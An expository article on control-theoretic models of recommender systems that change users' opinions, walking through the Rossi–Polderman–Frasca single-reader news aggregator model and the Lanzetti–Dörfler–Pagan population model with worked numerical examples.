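# Models of recommender systems that change the opinions they learn from

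## Opinions, engagement and the feedback loop

A recommender system is software that selects which few of an online platform's many articles, videos, posts or products each user sees. Some mathematical models describe the feedback loop between such a system and its users, in which recommendations change opinions, opinions change what users click on, and clicks change the next recommendations. Researchers use these models to work out where opinions end up when the system selects content only to attract users' attention, and how much the outcome depends on the selection rule. Two papers set the pattern for these models. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models a single reader of a news aggregator, and *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) extends the analysis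 to a whole population.

### Engagement and the filter bubble

A recommender tries to raise engagement, which platforms measure by clicks, likes, purchases or watch time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the system uses logs of past behaviour to estimate how likely a user is to engage with each item, turns the estimate into a score, and puts the highest-scoring items at the top of the feed. Some researchers aim at longer-term outcomes such as satisfaction or retention, but the data are sparse and the feedback arrives late. The objective does not include opinions, so any change the recommender causes in them is a side effect of trying to raise engagement.

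*The Filter Bubble* (Pariser, 2011) gave public concern about personalisation a slogan. The book started from Google's decision in December 2009 to tailor search results by predicting what each user would most likely click on. In an interview with The Marginalian (2011), published under the book's title, Pariser defined a filter bubble as "the personal universe of information that you live in online", and complained that what people are likely to click on differs from what they need to know. He made the political argument in a newspaper article that Who Built America? reprints as *The Filter Bubble*. Two people who search for "Egypt" may get quite different results, he wrote, and democracy depends on citizens who can engage with several viewpoints, which is hard if the internet offers them only material that matches the views they already hold.

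The term's meaning has since varied. *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) collects definitions ranging from Pariser's to any fall over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, and concludes that findings based on such different measures are no longer comparable. Modellers usually use the term narrowly, for a state in which personalisation leaves a user seeing mostly content that matches their opinions.

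Suppose an auditor records one day's recommendations and finds that a user who favours some policy sees mainly articles in favour of it. The user may have held this view all along and the system learned it, or the user may have begun near the middle and been swayed by last year's recommendations. A static study cannot distinguish these histories or show where the user's opinion is heading. Stray and colleagues therefore divide the problem into three quantities (what users engage with, what they see and what they think) and the causal links between them. In 2023 they judged that each link probably exists, often with small effects that depend on the context, but that no study of real users had yet measured all the links consistently enough to establish a complete loop.

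Engineers distinguish open-loop systems, whose output never returns as an input, from closed-loop systems, whose output does. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this distinction to automated decisions. It uses the term "individual feedback loop" for a decision that changes the person it concerns, and its example is news recommendations that shift a reader's political opinion. A second loop can run through the data, because a system that retrains on its users' reactions collects reactions only to the items it showed them. De Pasquale and colleagues stress that a one-time correction may not last, because the loop keeps running and can bring the imbalance back.

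### Opinions and clicks as numbers

Modellers need opinions in numerical form, which surveys already provide. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) lists the common formats, including the five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and the European Social Survey's scale from 0 to 10, on which respondents say, for instance, whether European unification has gone too far or should go further. Models with continuous opinions usually rescale such answers to run from 0 to 1 or from -1 to +1. On the scale from -1 to +1, -1 means complete opposition, 0 means neutrality and +1 means complete support, so a survey answer of 8 out of 10 becomes an opinion of 0.6. Content also gets a number on this scale, called its position, which represents the side an article takes and how strongly it does so.

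Representing a person's opinion on an issue as a single number leaves out a lot. The number cannot distinguish a person who has never thought about immigration from one who has thought about it for years and remains torn.

The models also need a rule for engagement, and here they bring in confirmation bias. Psychologists mean by this an unintentional tendency to seek out and interpret evidence in ways that support what one already believes. The models keep only the part that a recommender can observe, a higher chance of engaging with content close to one's own opinion. Rossi and colleagues, whose articles are either fully for (+1) or fully against (-1), write it as

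chance of a click = ½ + ½ × opinion × position

A reader with an opinion of 0.30 clicks on a supportive article with probability 0.65 and on a hostile one with probability 0.35. A neutral reader clicks on each with probability 0.5. Lanzetti and colleagues allow positions anywhere on a continuous scale and require only that the system's reward falls as the distance between opinion and content grows.

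In both models, the bias affects what the user clicks but not how items change her opinion. Every item the system shows influences her, whether or not she clicks it. Rossi and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that any slant in the user's final opinion must then come from slanted recommendations. They call it conservative because a user influenced only by the articles she clicked would take in a mix tilted further towards her own side. The click rule is easier to criticise. As De Pasquale and colleagues point out, people also engage with content that offends or enrages them, and a recommender would learn something quite different from such users' clicks.

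### The opinion update and its resting point

The rule for how opinions move comes from sociology. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990), in *Social influence and opinions*, modelled a group whose members repeatedly revise their views in the light of one another's, while the conditions that formed their first opinions go on acting throughout. Remove the other people, put a stream of content in their place, and the update for a single user is

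next opinion = α × prejudice + β × current opinion + γ × content

The prejudice is the user's initial opinion, which keeps pulling on every later one. The prejudice weight α, the memory weight β and the content weight γ are non-negative and add to 1. In symbols, with x₀ for the prejudice, x(t) for the opinion at step t and p(t) for the position of the item shown at that step:

x(t+1) = αx₀ + βx(t) + γp(t)

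*Learning hidden influences in large-scale dynamical social networks* (2020) repeats one explanation from the literature for why a first opinion never fades in this model, which is that the prejudice stands for outside influences that shaped people in the past and still affect them. Proskurnikov and Tempo's *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) notes that, unlike many models of opinion formation, this one has passed experimental tests on small and medium-sized groups. Applying the same equation to a person scrolling through headlines, rather than to people in a group, is a further assumption. The equation also rules out backlash. Because the next opinion is a weighted average, an article can pull a user towards its own position or leave them where they are, but it can't push them away.

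Now let every item have the same position p. The opinion stops moving at the value x* that the update returns unchanged:

x* = αx₀ + βx* + γp

Taking the β term to the left gives (1-β)x* = αx₀ + γp. Since the weights add to 1, 1-β equals α+γ, and dividing by it yields

x* = ηx₀ + (1-η)p, where η = α/(α+γ)

The anchoring share η is the weight of the prejudice in the user's final opinion. Subtracting x* from both sides of the update shows that the gap between the current opinion and the resting point shrinks by the factor β at each step. Memory therefore determines how fast the opinion settles but not where it settles. Friedkin and Johnsen had already found the same result for two people, one of whom never changes opinion. The other moves by a fixed fraction of their initial disagreement, and that fraction is 1-η in the present notation.

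Real feeds mix items with different positions, so the user's opinion keeps fluctuating. The formula still gives its long-run average if p is the average position of the content. This follows from averaging both sides of the update over many steps. Because opinions stay within bounds, the averages of the "next" and "current" opinions become equal, and the algebra above still applies. The argument holds however the system chooses the items, so even a recommender that reacts to every click can shift a user's average opinion only by shifting p.

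Take the weights that Rossi and colleagues use in several simulations, α = 0.15, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.15, with a prejudice of 0.30. Here η is one half. If every article is supportive, the opinion goes from 0.30 to 0.405, then to about 0.48 and 0.53, and closes in on 0.65. Other feeds lead the same user elsewhere:

| Feed | Average position p | Average opinion in the long run | Chance of clicking a supportive article at that opinion |
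|---|---|---|---|
| All articles supportive | 1.0 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| 19 in 20 supportive | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Half and half | 0 | 0.15 | 0.58 |
| 19 in 20 hostile | -0.9 | -0.30 | 0.35 |

The balanced feed halves the user's opinion, so its effect is not neutral. Only a feed with an average position of 0.30 would leave the user's average opinion where it began.

With α = 0, there is no anchor, η is zero, and the user's opinion ends up matching the feed. De Pasquale and colleagues use an update of this kind to illustrate the most extreme form of the loop. Their recommender shows fully supportive content to anyone above the midpoint of the scale and fully hostile content to anyone below it, so two groups that start just on either side of the midpoint end up at opposite ends. With a positive α, the same rule would still separate the groups, but each user would stop short of the extreme.

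### Exploration and exploitation

The two founding models share the resting-point formula but differ in how p arises. In both, the system has to discover what the user likes by trial. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown odds. Each pull can win money and also gives the gambler information about that machine's odds. Exploitation means playing the machine with the best record so far, and exploration means trying another in case the records so far are misleading.

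An example with two articles shows why exploration matters. Suppose the system offers the user with opinion 0.30 one supportive and one hostile article. Roughly one time in eight, the user will click on the hostile article and ignore the supportive one. After this single showing of each, the recorded click rate is 100% for hostile articles and 0% for supportive ones. A system that only exploits will then show hostile articles forever, because their click rate can never fall to zero and the rate for supportive articles stays at zero unless the system shows another one.

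This error changes the user's click probabilities, whereas with ordinary slot machines the odds would stay the same and the error would only lose money. A user shown only hostile articles drifts from an opinion of 0.30 to -0.35, where the chance of a click is about 0.68 for a hostile article and 0.32 for a supportive one. The system's estimate of the user, which was wrong at first, has become correct, and later clicks will support it.

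A common remedy is epsilon-greedy selection, which shows the option with the best record most of the time and a random one otherwise. Rossi and colleagues use it to choose between their two positions, with ε as the chance of showing the less successful one. The feed is random at ε = 0.5, and smaller values personalise more strongly. The rows with 19 articles in 20 on one side correspond to ε = 0.05. Lanzetti and colleagues use best-past selection, which repeats the item that earned the highest reward at any earlier step and tries a random item every T steps.

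### From one user to a population

An observer outside a platform rarely follows its many users individually. A survey instead measures the opinion distribution, which is how many people hold each opinion on the scale. The distribution does not show which user holds which opinion. If one user moves from -0.5 to 0.5 while another moves from 0.5 to -0.5, the distribution is unchanged, even though each user has crossed half the scale.

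Four questions apply to any model of this kind: whose opinions move, in which direction, how far, and whether the movement shows in the population's distribution. By the resting-point formula, a single user's average opinion settles at a distance of (1-η) × |p - x₀| from the prejudice, so users move most when they are weakly anchored or their feed lies far from where they started. On direction, public debate tends to conflate radicalisation, which is movement towards the extremes of the scale, with polarisation, which is movement away from the population's average. If everyone moves from 0.3 to 0.6, the population has radicalised without polarising. If everyone starts at 0.8 and half of them drift back to neutral, the population has polarised although nobody has become more extreme.

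## One user and two kinds of article: the Rossi, Polderman and Frasca model

Rossi and colleagues model a news aggregator that sends one reader one article at a time about a single issue. Every article is either fully supportive (position +1) or fully hostile (position -1), and the aggregator chooses between them only to collect clicks. The model is simple enough that most of its results take only a few lines of algebra. It circulated as a preprint for several years before the journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Control of Network Systems* in 2022.

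### One round of the loop

The aggregator keeps four counters: how many supportive articles it has shown, how many of those the user clicked, and the same two numbers for hostile articles. These counters and the user's opinion, which the aggregator never observes, describe the whole system at any moment.

1. The aggregator divides clicks by articles shown, separately for each side, and compares the two click ratios.
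2. It shows an article from the side with the higher ratio with probability 1-ε, and one from the other side with probability ε. If the ratios are equal, it tosses a fair coin.
3. The user clicks with probability ½ + ½ × opinion × position, and the aggregator updates its counters.
4. Her opinion moves to αx₀ + βx(t) + γp(t), whether she clicked or not.

In the opening two rounds the aggregator shows one article from each side, in random order, so that both ratios exist.

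For a mild supporter with a prejudice of 0.33, weights α = 0.20, β = 0.70 and γ = 0.10, and ε = 0.05, supportive articles have the higher ratio after two rounds in 43% of cases, averaged over both orders of the opening articles. Hostile articles have the higher ratio in 12% of cases, and the ratios are tied in the rest. When hostile articles lead, the aggregator starts sending this mild supporter 19 hostile articles in every 20.

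The aggregator can still recover, since the occasional supportive article lets it learn that she likes such articles, but it has little time. Under such a feed, her expected opinion crosses zero after about five articles, and from then on she actually is more likely to click hostile articles than supportive ones. The ratios also weight every click equally, so clicks she made when she held a different opinion still count as much as recent ones.

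### Why skipped headlines count

The click rule comes from work on book recommendations. Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, imagined a shop with red and blue books and treated the share of red books in a user's collection, s, as her opinion. A biased user accepts a recommended red book with probability s and a blue one with probability 1-s. On a scale from -1 to +1, her opinion is 2s - 1, so s equals ½ + ½ × opinion, which is the aggregator's click probability for a supportive article.

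Dandekar and colleagues meant this as a simple form of biased assimilation, the tendency to accept confirming evidence at face value while criticizing other evidence. In the classic experiment they cite, people on both sides of an issue became more extreme after seeing the same inconclusive evidence. Their book buyer's opinion changes only when she accepts a recommendation, so her bias affects which recommendations influence her.

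Rossi and colleagues keep the acceptance probabilities, but the opinion update does not use them. In their equations, a headline the user skips moves her opinion as much as an article she opens. A later summary by Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, may obscure this because it describes the opinion as changing through consumption of the article.

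A random feed (ε = 0.5) has an average position of zero whatever the user clicks, so with this update her average opinion settles at ηx₀. For the mild supporter, x₀ is 0.33 and η is 0.20/0.30, or two thirds, which gives 0.22. Any difference from 0.22, rather than from her initial 0.33, is therefore the effect of the aggregator's reaction to her clicks.

The model's reader therefore becomes more moderate when she sees balanced content, whereas the people in the biased-assimilation experiment hardened in their views. Any radicalisation in the model comes from a one-sided feed, not from biased reasoning by the reader.

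### Two feeds that confirm themselves

In simulations with small ε, almost every run ends up with a clear majority of either supportive or hostile articles. Rossi and colleagues call these +1-majority and -1-majority trajectories and analyse them separately, since an average over all runs would describe neither group.

Suppose supportive articles take the lead in the click ratios and keep it. The feed is then supportive with probability 1-ε and hostile with probability ε, so its average position is (1-ε) - ε, or 1-2ε. The resting-point formula gives the user's long-run average opinion:

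x⁺ = ηx₀ + (1-η)(1-2ε)

If hostile articles keep the lead instead, the average position changes sign:

x⁻ = ηx₀ - (1-η)(1-2ε)

The two outcomes differ by 2(1-η)(1-2ε). This gap does not depend on the user's prejudice, so which side happens to lead makes the same difference to a committed user as to a neutral one, provided both outcomes are possible for each.

The click-through rates follow from the click rule. In a +1-majority feed, a share 1-ε of the articles earns clicks at an average rate of ½ + ½x⁺, and a share ε earns them at ½ - ½x⁺. Adding the two contributions gives

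click-through rate = ½ + ½(1-2ε)x⁺

and the corresponding rate for a -1-majority feed is ½ - ½(1-2ε)x⁻. A random feed earns exactly ½ from every user, because whatever she adds to the odds of one side she takes from the other.

For the mild supporter, (1-η)(1-2ε) is one third of 0.9, or 0.30. Her opinion settles at 0.52 in a +1-majority feed and -0.08 in a -1-majority feed, compared with 0.22 in a random feed. The click-through rates are 0.734, 0.536 and 0.5, respectively. The aggregator therefore gets more clicks than a random feed would even when it wrongly gives her a -1-majority feed, so it could never detect the mistake from its own statistics.

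With the same weights and the same ε, other users end up as follows (click-through rates in parentheses):

| Prejudice | Random feed | +1-majority feed | -1-majority feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (0.5) | 0.30 (0.635) | -0.30 (0.635) |
| 0.10 | 0.07 (0.5) | 0.37 (0.665) | -0.23 (0.605) |
| 0.33 | 0.22 (0.5) | 0.52 (0.734) | -0.08 (0.536) |
| 0.60 | 0.40 (0.5) | 0.70 (0.815) | cannot last |
| 1.00 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.97 (0.935) | cannot last |

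Rossi and colleagues conclude that personalised recommendations favour the emergence of more extreme opinions. They call this polarisation, though radicalisation is the more exact word for a single user. Their conclusion holds for most of their trajectories, but not all. A feed of mostly -1 articles moves the mild supporter from 0.33 to -0.08, so she changes sides but ends closer to neutral than she began. With these weights, the same happens to anyone whose prejudice lies between 0.18 and 0.45. A user who starts at 0.10 and gets the same feed does become more extreme, but in the opposite direction to her original leaning. A user whose prejudice is beyond 1-2ε, such as a fully convinced supporter, softens slightly even in a feed that suits her, because one article in 20 disagrees with her.

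Whether "most" is accurate also depends on the users' prejudices. The simulations give every prejudice from -1 to +1 the same number of runs, but a real population might cluster in the range where mistaken feeds make people's opinions milder, or well outside it.

### Which users can end up on either side

The table's "cannot last" entries come from a consistency check. A feed keeps its majority only if the favoured side goes on earning the higher click ratio. In a +1-majority feed the long-run ratios are ½ + ½x⁺ for supportive articles and ½ - ½x⁺ for hostile ones, and the difference between them is simply x⁺. Supportive articles can therefore stay ahead only if the feed brings the user to a positive opinion. Setting x⁺ > 0 and dividing by η, with (1-η)/η = γ/α, gives

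x₀ > -(γ/α)(1-2ε)

By the same reasoning, hostile articles can stay ahead only if

x₀ < (γ/α)(1-2ε)

Users whose prejudice lies between these two thresholds can end up with either feed. A user whose prejudice lies outside them will eventually get a feed that matches it, because an opposing feed doesn't move her opinion to its side and its click ratio falls below that of the matching feed.

In the worked example the thresholds are ±0.45. The user at 0.33 can end up preferring either kind of article. The user at 0.60 would still hold an opinion of 0.10 after a long run of mostly hostile articles, and would still prefer the supportive ones.

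The thresholds depend mainly on the ratio γ/α, which compares the weight of new content with the weight of the prejudice. If the two weights are equal, the thresholds at ε = 0.05 move out to ±0.90, and even a user who begins at 0.85 could in principle finish at -0.025 and click slightly more often on hostile articles. If new content weighs much more than the prejudice, a mistaken feed could reverse the opinion of any user on the scale. Memory doesn't affect the thresholds, but it does affect how quickly a user's opinion shifts to match a wrong guess.

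### What the simulations found

Rossi and colleagues checked the formulas against 1,000 runs for each of 21 prejudices, from -1 to +1 at intervals of 0.1. Each run lasted 1,000 steps, with α = γ = 0.15. The average opinions fell into two bands, one around x⁺ and one around x⁻, while a random feed produced a single band around ηx₀.

They then repeated the exercise with the weights of the worked example and 5,000 steps per run, and recorded how often each majority occurred. When the user's prejudice was beyond ±0.45, the feed always agreed with it. Between these thresholds, some feeds agreed with the prejudice and others opposed it, and agreement was more common when the prejudice was stronger. A mistaken feed is therefore impossible beyond the thresholds, but its probability between them comes only from the simulations, not from the formulas.

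A further set of runs tested whether the results depend on the particular weights chosen. It covered 116 combinations of α, β and γ, 66 on a regular grid and 50 random, with 1,000 runs for each. When the prejudice was zero, the two majorities were about equally common for every combination. The average click-through rate rose from 0.5 when new content had no weight to about 0.9 when the prejudice had no weight.

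With a prejudice of 0.33, the share of runs with a +1 majority ranged from one half to all, and a sharp, straight boundary separated the combinations of weights that guaranteed a supportive feed from the others. The threshold formula explains this boundary. At ε = 0.05, a prejudice of 0.33 equals the threshold when γ/α is about 0.37, and combinations with the same γ/α lie on a straight line in the space of weights.

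In these runs, the aggregator easily learns which kind of article a stubborn user (one with a heavy prejudice weight) prefers, because her clicks consistently favor that kind. But her opinion never becomes extreme enough for her to click on nearly everything it sends her.

### The price of less distortion

Rossi and colleagues define opinion distortion as the difference between the user's long-run opinion and the opinion a random feed would give her:

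D = ±(1-η)(1-2ε)

The plus sign applies to a +1-majority feed and the minus sign to a -1-majority feed. The click gain is the corresponding difference in click-through rates:

G = ±½ηx₀(1-2ε) + ½(1-η)(1-2ε)²

The first term measures the benefit of matching articles to the mild supporter's existing view. If her opinion stayed at the random-feed value of 0.22, sending her 19 supportive articles in 20 would raise the click-through rate from 0.5 to 0.599. The second term adds another 0.135, which comes from the shift in her opinion from 0.22 to 0.52. More than half of the total gain of 0.234 therefore comes from changing her opinion. In a -1-majority feed, the first term is negative because the articles contradict her, and the aggregator gains only because her opinion has moved. The selection rule compares only click ratios, and users with more extreme opinions are easier to get clicks from.

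Both quantities depend on ε through 1-2ε alone. Solving the first equation for 1-2ε and substituting it into the second leaves

G = ½(α/γ)x₀D + ½((α+γ)/γ)D²

ε has dropped out. The relation between distortion and clicks depends only on the user's prejudice and weights, and the choice of ε decides where on the curve the system sits. Simulations with 17 values of ε, from 0.001 to 0.5, followed the curve closely.

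For the mild supporter the relation is G = 0.33D + 1.5D², and different settings of ε give:

| ε | Opinion, +1-majority | Click-through rate | Opinion, -1-majority | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.768 | -0.11 | 0.552 |
| 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.734 | -0.08 | 0.536 |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.695 | -0.05 | 0.519 |
| 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.597 | cannot last | |
| 0.335 | 0.33 | 0.554 | cannot last | |
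| 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.500 | | |

In both pairs of columns, distortion and the click-through rate fall together from top to bottom. A platform that wanted to moderate its influence would lose the most clicks at the first step, because the click-through rate falls fastest where the feed is most one-sided. Starting from ε = 0.05, removing the first third of the distortion lowers the click-through rate by 0.108, the next third by 0.078 and the last by 0.048.

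The user's average opinion equals her prejudice only in the row for ε = 0.335. Two thirds of the articles are then supportive, and the aggregator still gets more clicks than a random feed would. But to keep any user's average opinion equal to her prejudice, ε must be half the distance between that prejudice and the nearer end of the scale, so a platform with many users would need to know each one's original opinion.

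The trade-off also holds for -1-majority feeds. Such a feed lasts only if it pushes this user's opinion past zero, which takes a distortion of more than 0.22. The formula for G allows clicks to increase as distortion shrinks only when the size of the distortion is below 0.11 for her, so this cannot happen in a feed that lasts. The same argument works for every combination of weights.

The rule can fail when a change in ε moves the user from one kind of feed to the other. Above ε = 0.17, the mild supporter no longer stays in a feed with a -1 majority. If she is stuck in one at ε = 0.05, raising ε slightly past 0.17 will eventually return her to a supportive feed. Correcting this mistake reduces the size of her distortion from 0.30 to about 0.22 and raises the click-through rate from 0.536 to about 0.645. Across many mild supporters, the aggregator would probably still lose clicks by raising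 ε, because 0.645 exceeds their average click-through rate at ε = 0.05 only if more than 45% of them had ended up with hostile feeds.

The same curve holds for epsilon-greedy selection and for any rule that shows supportive articles a constant share of the time, regardless of the user's current opinion. That share sets the average position of the articles she sees, which determines her opinion and click-through rate. Better tuning cannot move a platform off the curve. To do that, the platform would have to change what it rewards or what it offers, as several later designs do.

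*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2019) models users whose interests can drift to extremes, and finds that continuous random exploration slows this drift, as does a steadily growing pool of items. In the aggregator model, the user's prejudice already prevents this drift, so ε affects the opinion's final value as well as how fast the opinion reaches it.

### How far the formulas can be trusted

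The original derivation assumes that one side leads the click ratios throughout. For the +1-majority case, it takes the average over all runs in which supportive articles have led at every step so far, and writes an equation linking this average at one step to the average at the next. Runs in which supportive articles lose the lead between the two steps are included in the first average but not the second, and the derivation doesn't account for this difference.

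The error is small when the counters are large and one side is well ahead, because a single click then rarely changes the leader. It matters more in the early rounds and in close contests. The formulas are therefore approximations, and the results rest partly on simulations. In a later talk, Rossi and colleagues listed justifying the assumptions of their analysis as an open problem. Lanzetti and colleagues had a similar problem with best-past selection, where every exploratory item splits the possible histories in two, and they solved only special cases by hand.

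The limiting values also hold under the weaker assumption that the lead eventually stops changing. The average position of the user's feed then tends to 1-2ε or to its negative, however often the lead changed before. Her long-run average opinion depends only on that average position, so the opinions, click-through rates and thresholds all follow. The open questions are whether the lead always settles and how likely it is to settle on each side.

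In the worked example, the mild supporter in a -1-majority feed clicks on 54% of hostile articles and 46% of supportive ones, a margin of 0.08. After 1,000 steps the aggregator has shown her only about 50 supportive articles, too few to measure their click rate to better than about ±0.07. A chance run of clicks can easily lift that measured rate above the rate for hostile articles. Her opinion then recovers within a few steps, and she soon clicks on three supportive articles in four, which keeps their measured rate higher. A reversal in the other direction is much less likely, since the margin in a +1-majority feed is 0.52. One published sample run begins with mostly hostile articles and turns into a +1-majority trajectory. The share of users with a mistaken feed may therefore depend on how long the model runs.

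A more basic assumption of the model is that headlines change a user's opinion even when she doesn't click on them. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) uses a variant in which content influences a user only if she clicks on it. When she doesn't click, the variant scales up the weights of prejudice and memory so that they add to 1, and her opinion drifts back towards its starting point.

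Combining this update with the aggregator's click rule changes the worked example. In a random feed, the average position of the articles she clicks equals her own opinion, so she stays at 0.33 instead of softening to 0.22. In a feed where 19 of every 20 articles are supportive, she settles at about 0.49, slightly below the 0.52 of the original model. She clicks a more agreeable mix of articles than the feed as a whole, but she takes in fewer articles.

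In a feed where 19 of every 20 articles are hostile, her opinion under the click-only update settles at about 0.12. Because this is still positive, supportive articles would do better than hostile ones again, and the feed could not stay hostile. For this user, a wrong guess can be self-fulfilling only if headlines persuade her even when she scrolls past them.

### Two positions, one reader, no friends

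Restricting articles to the positions +1 and -1 gives the aggregator only two options, which makes the algebra manageable. It also means that no article is more moderate than the user. A balanced feed is therefore a mixture of opposite extremes, and any one-sided feed pulls almost every user towards an extreme.

The restriction to two positions also hides the fact that the click rule favours articles that are extreme on the user's side, whereas confirmation bias in the usual sense would favour articles close to her view. With only two positions, the nearer extreme is also the one on her side, so both versions favour the same article. If the same formula applied to positions in between, a user with an opinion of 0.52 would click on an article at +1 with probability 0.76 and on one that matched her opinion exactly with probability 0.64. Every user would click on a neutral article with probability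 0.5. *Network-aware Recommender System via Online Feedback Optimization* (2024), which allows intermediate positions, uses a rule with this property and describes it as lower engagement with less polarised content. With a wider range of content, the choice between the two versions can determine whether a recommender that maximises clicks would gain any by pushing people towards the extremes.

The model's other large simplification is that it has only one user. Rossi and colleagues argue that this isolates the loop between opinion and recommendations, but they accept that it leaves out two effects of collaborative filtering, which real recommenders use to predict a person's taste from the behaviour of similar people. An aggregator with such information might detect from the start that the user leans towards support, and would be less likely to make a mistake after two trial articles. However,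 its errors could affect many similar users at once.

The model also omits social influence. Only recommendations and her own prejudice move the user's opinion, although people also hear from friends, directly and through what their friends' activity brings into the feed. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca cite research on Facebook suggesting that users' social connections filter political content more than the platform's algorithm does. If that holds generally, a single-user model overstates the recommender's part in opinion change.

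In the talk, Rossi and colleagues call their model "conceptual". They consider each of its ingredients sound but say the model is hard to fit or test against data, partly because platforms and people are far more complicated than the model and partly because few good records cover the whole loop. The extensions they list include more than two positions, several articles shown at once, and many users connected through a network.

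## A population and a continuous range of content: the Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan model

At the 2023 IEEE Conference on Decision and Control, Lanzetti and colleagues presented a model that applies the opinion update of the one-user model to a population in which each user has her own prejudice and feed. Their main finding is that the distribution of opinions can stay almost the same while individual users' opinions change a great deal.

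### What changes from the one-user model

Positions and opinions can now be any real number, so an article can be moderate and the scale has no ends. The value +1 no longer has a special status. If opinions follow the standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), about a third of users have opinions above +1 or below −1.

This model replaces the click with a reward, which could represent watch time and falls as the item gets further from the user's opinion. In Rossi and colleagues' model, clicks are random, so the aggregator needs to show many articles to learn what a reader likes. Here, showing an item once is enough to tell whether it fits the user better or worse than each earlier item did when it was shown. The exact shape of the reward function makes no difference, because the system only compares rewards.

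As in the one-user model, every item moves the user's opinion. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) describes Lanzetti and colleagues' users as completely passive because they consume whatever the system recommends.

All users share the same weights α, β and γ and differ only in their prejudices. The system keeps a separate record for each user but draws random items for everyone from the same content distribution. Users do not influence each other. Lanzetti and colleagues argue that any such influence added to the model should run through the recommender, for example by using one person's history to choose items for similar people.

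### Best-past selection, step by step

At step 0 the system has no record, so it shows a random item. After that it repeats the item with the highest reward so far, except every T steps, when it tries a random one. This resembles epsilon-greedy selection, but with exploration on a fixed schedule instead of by chance.

Suppose a user has a prejudice of 0.50 and weights α = 0.1, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.2. A trial takes place every five steps, and the random draws are -0.40, 0.30 and -0.70.

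| Step | Item shown | Reason | Opinion at that step | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.40 | random | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1 | -0.40 | only item on record | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 2 | -0.40 | best on record | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 4 | -0.40 | best on record | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.30 | random | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.30 | best on record | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.30 | best on record | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| 10 | -0.70 | random | 0.31 | 1.01 |
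| 11 | 0.30 | best on record | 0.12 | 0.18 |

The first item suits her badly, but the system repeats it because it has nothing to compare it with. By step 4 the distance between her opinion and the item has halved, entirely because her opinion has moved. The trial at step 5 succeeds. The trial at step 10 fails but still moves her opinion from 0.31 to 0.12, so exploration affects the user whether or not it finds a better item.

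### When a trial succeeds

Lanzetti and colleagues calculate the chance that a trial replaces the current item (their Lemma 1). The new item has to lie closer to the user's opinion than the current one does, so it must fall inside an interval centred on her opinion with the current item at one end. The chance of success is the share of the content distribution inside this interval. If positions are uniform between -1 and +1 and the interval fits within that range, the chance equals the distance between her opinion and the current item. At step 5 in the example, that would be 0.40.

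This calculation does not quite match the selection rule, because it evaluates both items at the user's current opinion, while the rule compares the new reward with stored rewards from earlier steps. At step 5, the best stored reward dates from step 4, when the distance was 0.44. A new item at a distance of 0.42 would earn more than that, although it is further from her current opinion than the old item. The chance of success is therefore 0.44. For a user without an anchor (α = 0), the distance shrinks by the factor β at every repeat, so comparing the new reward with one stored at the previous step makes success 1/β times as likely as the lemma implies, or 1.43 times at β = 0.7.

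The opposite mismatch can also occur. If the next trial after step 5 came only 20 steps later, the user's opinion would pass 0.30 on its way to a resting point of 0.37. At step 10 it would be within 0.01 of the item, and the recommender would record a near-perfect reward. A later trial at 0.34 would suit her better than the item at 0.30, but its reward would still be lower than the recorded one.

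The system cannot follow the lemma exactly, because it shows only one item at a time and so cannot measure what the old item would have earned at the moment of the trial. The difference affects how often trials succeed when T is finite, but not the two cases that Lanzetti and colleagues solve by hand, in which the system either never tries a second item or tries a new one at every step.

### Measuring individual and population shift

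The individual shift is the distance between a user's first and last opinions, averaged over users. The population shift needs a measure that ignores who holds which opinion, so Lanzetti and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that opinions would have to move to turn the first distribution into the last.

For opinions on a line, the most efficient plan keeps people in order, matching the lowest opinion before to the lowest opinion after, and so on up the scale. The Wasserstein distance is also the area between two curves, one for each distribution, that show the share of people below each point on the scale (Cao and Gong, 2024, *On the equivalence between Fourier-based and Wasserstein distances for probability measures*). A second version, called type 2, takes the square root of the average squared distance people move, so long moves count for more.

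The users' actual moves are one possible way to turn the initial opinion distribution into the final one, so the average individual shift is never smaller than the population shift. It can be much larger, as when users on opposite sides swap opinions.

In a plain-language summary, Lanzetti and colleagues illustrate this with the US presidential elections of 1960 and 1964. The Democrats won both, although California, Oregon and Washington moved towards them and Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina moved away. The comparison works only if one looks at the winner, because the national distribution also moved, with the Democratic share of the popular vote rising from about 50% to 61%.

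### One random item for ever

If T is infinite, the system draws one random item for each user and repeats it at every later step. By the resting-point formula, her opinion approaches

x* = ηx₀ + (1-η)p

where p is the position of that single item. The first item is random, so it is independent of her prejudice. Across the population, final opinions are therefore sums of two independent parts, a scaled prejudice and a scaled position.

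Mathematicians call the distribution of such a sum a convolution. To find it, one pairs each possible value of one part with each possible value of the other, adds the values and multiplies their probabilities. Suppose half the users start at -1 and half at +1, the items are split the same way, and η is one third. The scaled prejudice is then -1/3 or +1/3, and the scaled position is -2/3 or +2/3. The four combinations give final opinions of -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1, each held by a quarter of the users.

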